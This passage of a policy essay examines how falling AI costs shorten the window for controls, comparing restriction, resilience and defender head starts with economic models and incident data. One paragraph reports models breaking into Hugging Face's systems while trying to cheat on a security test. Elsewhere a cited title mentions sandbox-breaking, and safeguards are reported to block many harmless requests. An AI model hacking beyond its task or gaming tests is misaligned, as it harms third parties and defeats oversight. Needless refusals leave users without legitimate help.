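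A year's delay does limited damage to a rule for the newest systems. The threshold may cover some models that it no longer needs to, but it still covers the strongest ones, and only a few companies build those. Each new model also gives regulators another chance to act, however far the cost of running the last one has fallen. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

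The same one-year delay does much more harm to a rule about a fixed capability. In that year, the computation needed to train a model with the capability falls 2.7-fold, and the cost of running it falls about 13-fold. Each time regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, the rule would cover more developers, including many whose models were harmless, and it still wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

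Laws against harmful acts have no threshold to keep up to date, because they apply whichever model a person uses and whatever it costs. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and they will have more potential offenders to deal with as the capability gets cheaper.

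## Using the interval: restricting access or preparing defences

Overseers who learn of a dangerous capability while it is still expensive can use that time to keep it from dangerous users for longer or to prepare for the day those users get it. Most writers on the subject want some of both, but they disagree about which should come first, largely because they disagree about how long controls can last.

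### Lasting controls

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for lasting controls in a 2025 paper. They want to stop terrorists and other malicious groups from using AI to attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. Toner describes three parts to their plan: governments track where advanced chips go, developers protect their models' parameters from theft, and technical safeguards make models less likely to help with an attack. The parts depend on each other, because someone who steals the parameters can remove the safeguards, and a group that can buy enough chips can train its own model instead of stealing one.

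Toner agrees that the danger is real but thinks the plan has the wrong goal, because these attacks take a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner is more hopeful about controls aimed at the newest systems. Chip export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster with hundreds of thousands.

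Supporters of controls can reply that a temporary barrier is still worth having. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft by China and give defenders a head start. That position is easier to defend than indefinite restriction, but it is close to Toner's own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explicitly want to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely, and the evidence on costs gives strong reason to doubt that this is feasible.

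### The adaptation buffer

Toner would instead use the "adaptation buffer", the gap between the best models and widely available ones, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer can start before the oversight window, because a good forecast may come before the first demonstration. For example, OpenAI wrote in the safety documentation for its Deep Research product that its models were close to giving novices real help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

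There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to the capability, for example by keeping their strongest models private, or evaluators can foresee the capability earlier. Toner supports both, including limited controls that add some delay.

The buffer may be too short, an objection Toner largely accepts. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, or the operators of critical infrastructure might be unable to change their systems in time. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner would not "particularly like our chances". Toner claims only that preparing is a better use of the time than tightening access, which may be right even if preparation falls short.

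Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has much less experience with machines that act against their makers' wishes. An incident in 2026 shows why this limit matters. Epoch AI (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model combined at least three previously unknown flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. No malicious user was involved, and the stronger model was not yet available to anyone outside OpenAI.

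### Resilience first

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect restrictions to keep a capability out of wide reach for a few months at most, so they want governments to prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single barrier. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

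Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread over the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested their products automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws. For years, some automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

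Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that restrictions can harm people who have done nothing wrong. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. A society can't easily prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge the problem of speed, since an attacker can use a new model without the slow changes an organisation has to make. They accept that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early years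 of internet attacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that good defences work whichever model an attacker uses, so defenders don't have to predict the next one. This is convincing for familiar kinds of attack, such as exploiting an unpatched server, but less so for new ones. A more practical weakness, which they admit, is that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an executive order can restrict a few companies at once. They don't reject every restriction, and think testing before release could give defenders useful time if governments did it well.

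### How falling costs wear down controls

Controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes them. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out an economic model of how this happens:

1. Each potential user compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, and wants it if the value is higher.
2. The cost falls as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more users want it.
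3. The authorities are willing to let only some of them have it, so the number they need to keep out grows.
4. Keeping these users out takes enforcement, and the controls fail if the burden becomes greater than the authorities can sustain.

In this model, falling costs lead to failure only if other conditions hold at the same time, and policy can change some of those conditions. To see how much different policies might achieve, suppose that 10 untrusted groups would pay $10 million for a capability, 100 would pay $1 million, 1,000 would pay $100,000, and so on. The cost starts at $10 million and falls tenfold a year. The authorities have $1 billion a year to spend, and keeping out each group costs them $1 million a year. They reach their limit after two years, when the capability costs $100,000 and 1,000 groups would pay for it.

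| Policy | Time until enforcement exceeds the budget |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 years |
| Double the enforcement budget | 2.3 years |
| Double the cost of acquiring the capability | 2.3 years |
| Make enforcement cost grow with the square root of the number of groups | 5 years |

Doubling the budget or the acquisition cost adds less than four months. The last policy is far more effective because controlling 100 times as many groups then costs only 10 times as much. Cloud companies might achieve similar savings by checking many customers with the same software, although the amount of human review would still grow with the number of alerts.

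Sytsma likewise concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access give authorities a limited amount of time, which they can extend by choosing kinds of enforcement whose cost grows slowly. They should use that time to control the other things an attacker needs to do harm with the capability, since these may stay scarce after the models become common.

This advice suits biology better than computer security. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can refuse to sell to suspicious customers. Attacking a computer network may take little more than a model and an internet connection, so most of the preparation has to go into the systems that attackers might target.

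### What preparation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages by which an AI capability leads to harm: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three by making dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), preventing it from causing harm (defence) and limiting the wider effects if it does (remedy).

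The computer measures in the table below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The biological ones come from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan, and they fit the same three categories.

| | Computer attack on critical infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to bring attackers to justice, better detection of intrusions | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials |
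| Defence | AI tools that help defenders, networks for sharing information | Stocks of protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks |
| Remedy | Backup systems, plans for rapid repair, compensation | Vaccines and treatments that companies can produce quickly |

Some of these measures take weeks and others take years. Fixing a software flaw involves finding it, writing a patch and getting everyone to install it, and the last step can take longest. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable a very large number of unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. Open-weight models now take about four to eight months to match a new capability. That gives a well-run organisation time to install existing patches, but a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update may need longer.

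Publishing a patch can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Defenders may therefore have only days to install it, even if attackers could not have found the flaw without the patch.

Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, an exceptionally fast 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Nobody can finish a vaccine in advance for a pathogen that doesn't exist. Governments can use the interval to build factories, buy protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many related viruses, but only some of this is likely to be ready within months. Screening DNA orders is quicker where suppliers already have the software, and it works whichever AI model an attacker uses, even if they use none.

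Bernardi and colleagues take encouragement from earlier adaptations, including the fall in British pedestrian collisions and smoking. Both declines took decades. They are good evidence that societies adapt to new dangers, but not that they can do so in the months before a new AI capability becomes cheap.

### Giving defenders a head start

The most direct way to use the interval is to give defenders a capability before attackers can get it. Anthropic tried this in 2026. In April it announced that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It used the model to secure critical software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that by June Anthropic had upgraded selected defenders and suppliers of critical software to Mythos 5 and released a separate model, Fable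 5.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in computer security and biology. Organisations that work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is therefore using safeguards and identity checks, rather than price, to limit who gets the dangerous part of the capability.

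Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the condition for such a head start to work. Selected defenders must put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model, and before the developer releases it to everyone. Attackers might find a substitute by stealing the model, imitating it, buying access through an intermediary or using a rival's model. Commey assumes that the chance of each event stays constant over time, which gives

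chance that defenders are ready first = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × T))

where d is 1 divided by the defenders' average time to deploy, a is 1 divided by the attackers' average time to find a substitute, and T is the length of the head start, all measured in years. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute. The table uses that figure.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Two-month head start | Six-month head start | One-year head start |
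|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 45% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 year | 14% | 32% | 44% |

Fast deployment matters more than a long head start. Defenders who take a month on average to deploy do slightly better with two months' notice than those who take three months do with a year's notice. Even an unlimited head start would give defenders who take a year only about a 51% chance of deploying before attackers find a substitute.

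The assumed baseline may be too generous. If attackers took six months on average, which is closer to the recent lag of open-weight models, the 74% in the middle of the table would fall to 63%. The formula also treats deployment as a single event, but thousands of organisations have to protect themselves separately.

Restriction can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders take an average of 1.43 years to find a substitute for the restricted model, longer than sophisticated attackers, because the defenders have less money and fewer illegal options. After a year of restriction, about 61% of those attackers but only 50% of those defenders would have an equally good model, so releasing the restricted one at that point would help the defenders more.

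This isn't enough to justify open release, as Commey recognises. Casual attackers can rarely find a substitute, so an open release would give them nearly the full capability at once, and nobody could take it back. Commey tested four policies, from strict control to release with few restrictions, and found that each was best under some assumptions. The most useful part of the model is its list of what to measure before a release, especially how quickly attackers and defenders would find substitutes.

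Project Glasswing partly avoids the problem by giving selected defenders early access. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power companies and small government agencies also need help. Safeguards on the public model can also hinder defenders. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If both are right, more than half of what the earlier safeguards blocked was probably harmless.

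### Results so far

The clearest sign that defenders have used their time is a surge in reported flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, added to a public database each month. The highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of which may not be public yet.

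Some of the increase may be due to more people looking for flaws, as Epoch AI notes, but better tools almost certainly account for part of it. The count doesn't show how many users installed the fixes. Getting them installed may be the harder part, and it is becoming more important. Clyde & Co cites a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon that covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, and in 13% they used stolen passwords or other credentials. The report came out too early to show much about the effect of the Mythos models.

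Evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced a cyber incident. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase over the period, which began around the launch of Fable 5. This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on the public, but the polls could easily miss a smaller change. In two polls of 1,000 people each, for example, a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to chance.

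The polls also miss attacks that people don't know about. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network or steals a company's designs may not affect anyone in the sample for months, if ever. The polls have no comparison group either, so a flat result could mean that safeguards worked, that defenders fixed enough flaws, or that attackers had not yet changed their methods.

Published reports of attacks have increased. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI.

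| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | — |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as 2025. The number had tripled the year before, so the total does not show a sudden acceleration after Mythos Preview. The more striking change is in the share of attacks in which AI did some of the work, which rose from 16% to 45%. But the database counts what companies, governments and journalists chose to publish, and interest in the subject has grown. AI use is confirmed for only about half of the attacks.

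The two sources are compatible, because a hundred more attacks on organisations would hardly affect a poll of the general public. Neither is a proper test of the head start, since attackers may not yet have had a model without safeguards that was as good as Mythos Preview. In October, GLM-5.3 was only about level with closed models from early 2026. At the usual lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. The months after that will better show whether defenders fixed enough in time.

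### Whether delay lengthens the interval

Developers could also try to gain time by slowing down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

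The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so when the run begins, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

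Postponing a capability by even the full six weeks would not lengthen the expensive interval, because it would only move the start. If open-weight developers carried on at their own pace, their lag behind the leader would shrink, for example from six months to about four and a half. If they depended on copying the leader, they would be delayed by six weeks too, and the lag would stay the same. The extra time would still help people who already knew what to prepare for, as Toner's idea of an early forecast suggests.

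The delay could also lengthen the interval by preventing theft. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it privately at once, without waiting for an open-weight developer to catch up. If six weeks of security work prevented a theft, it could preserve months of the interval. Lifland's estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out this benefit.

Delaying the release of a finished model has a more direct effect, because the capability already exists and evaluators and selected defenders can use it before the public can. Amodei says Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause extends the defenders' head start only until a competitor releases a similar model, which by Amodei's account is likely within a few months.

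Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Lifland estimates what each rule would do if it applied throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
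|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the longer period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group also has strong views on policy and wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The comparison still makes sense because a waiting period limits how much each new model speeds up the research behind the next, whereas postponing a single training run does so only once.

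Waiting periods could also keep capabilities expensive for longer. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a tenfold fall in cost would come about eight months sooner. A rule that prevented the doubling would therefore preserve far more of the interval than a six-week delay to one model could add. But the rule would have to slow the developers who make old capabilities cheaper as well as those who build new ones, and many of them work in China, where an American law would not apply.
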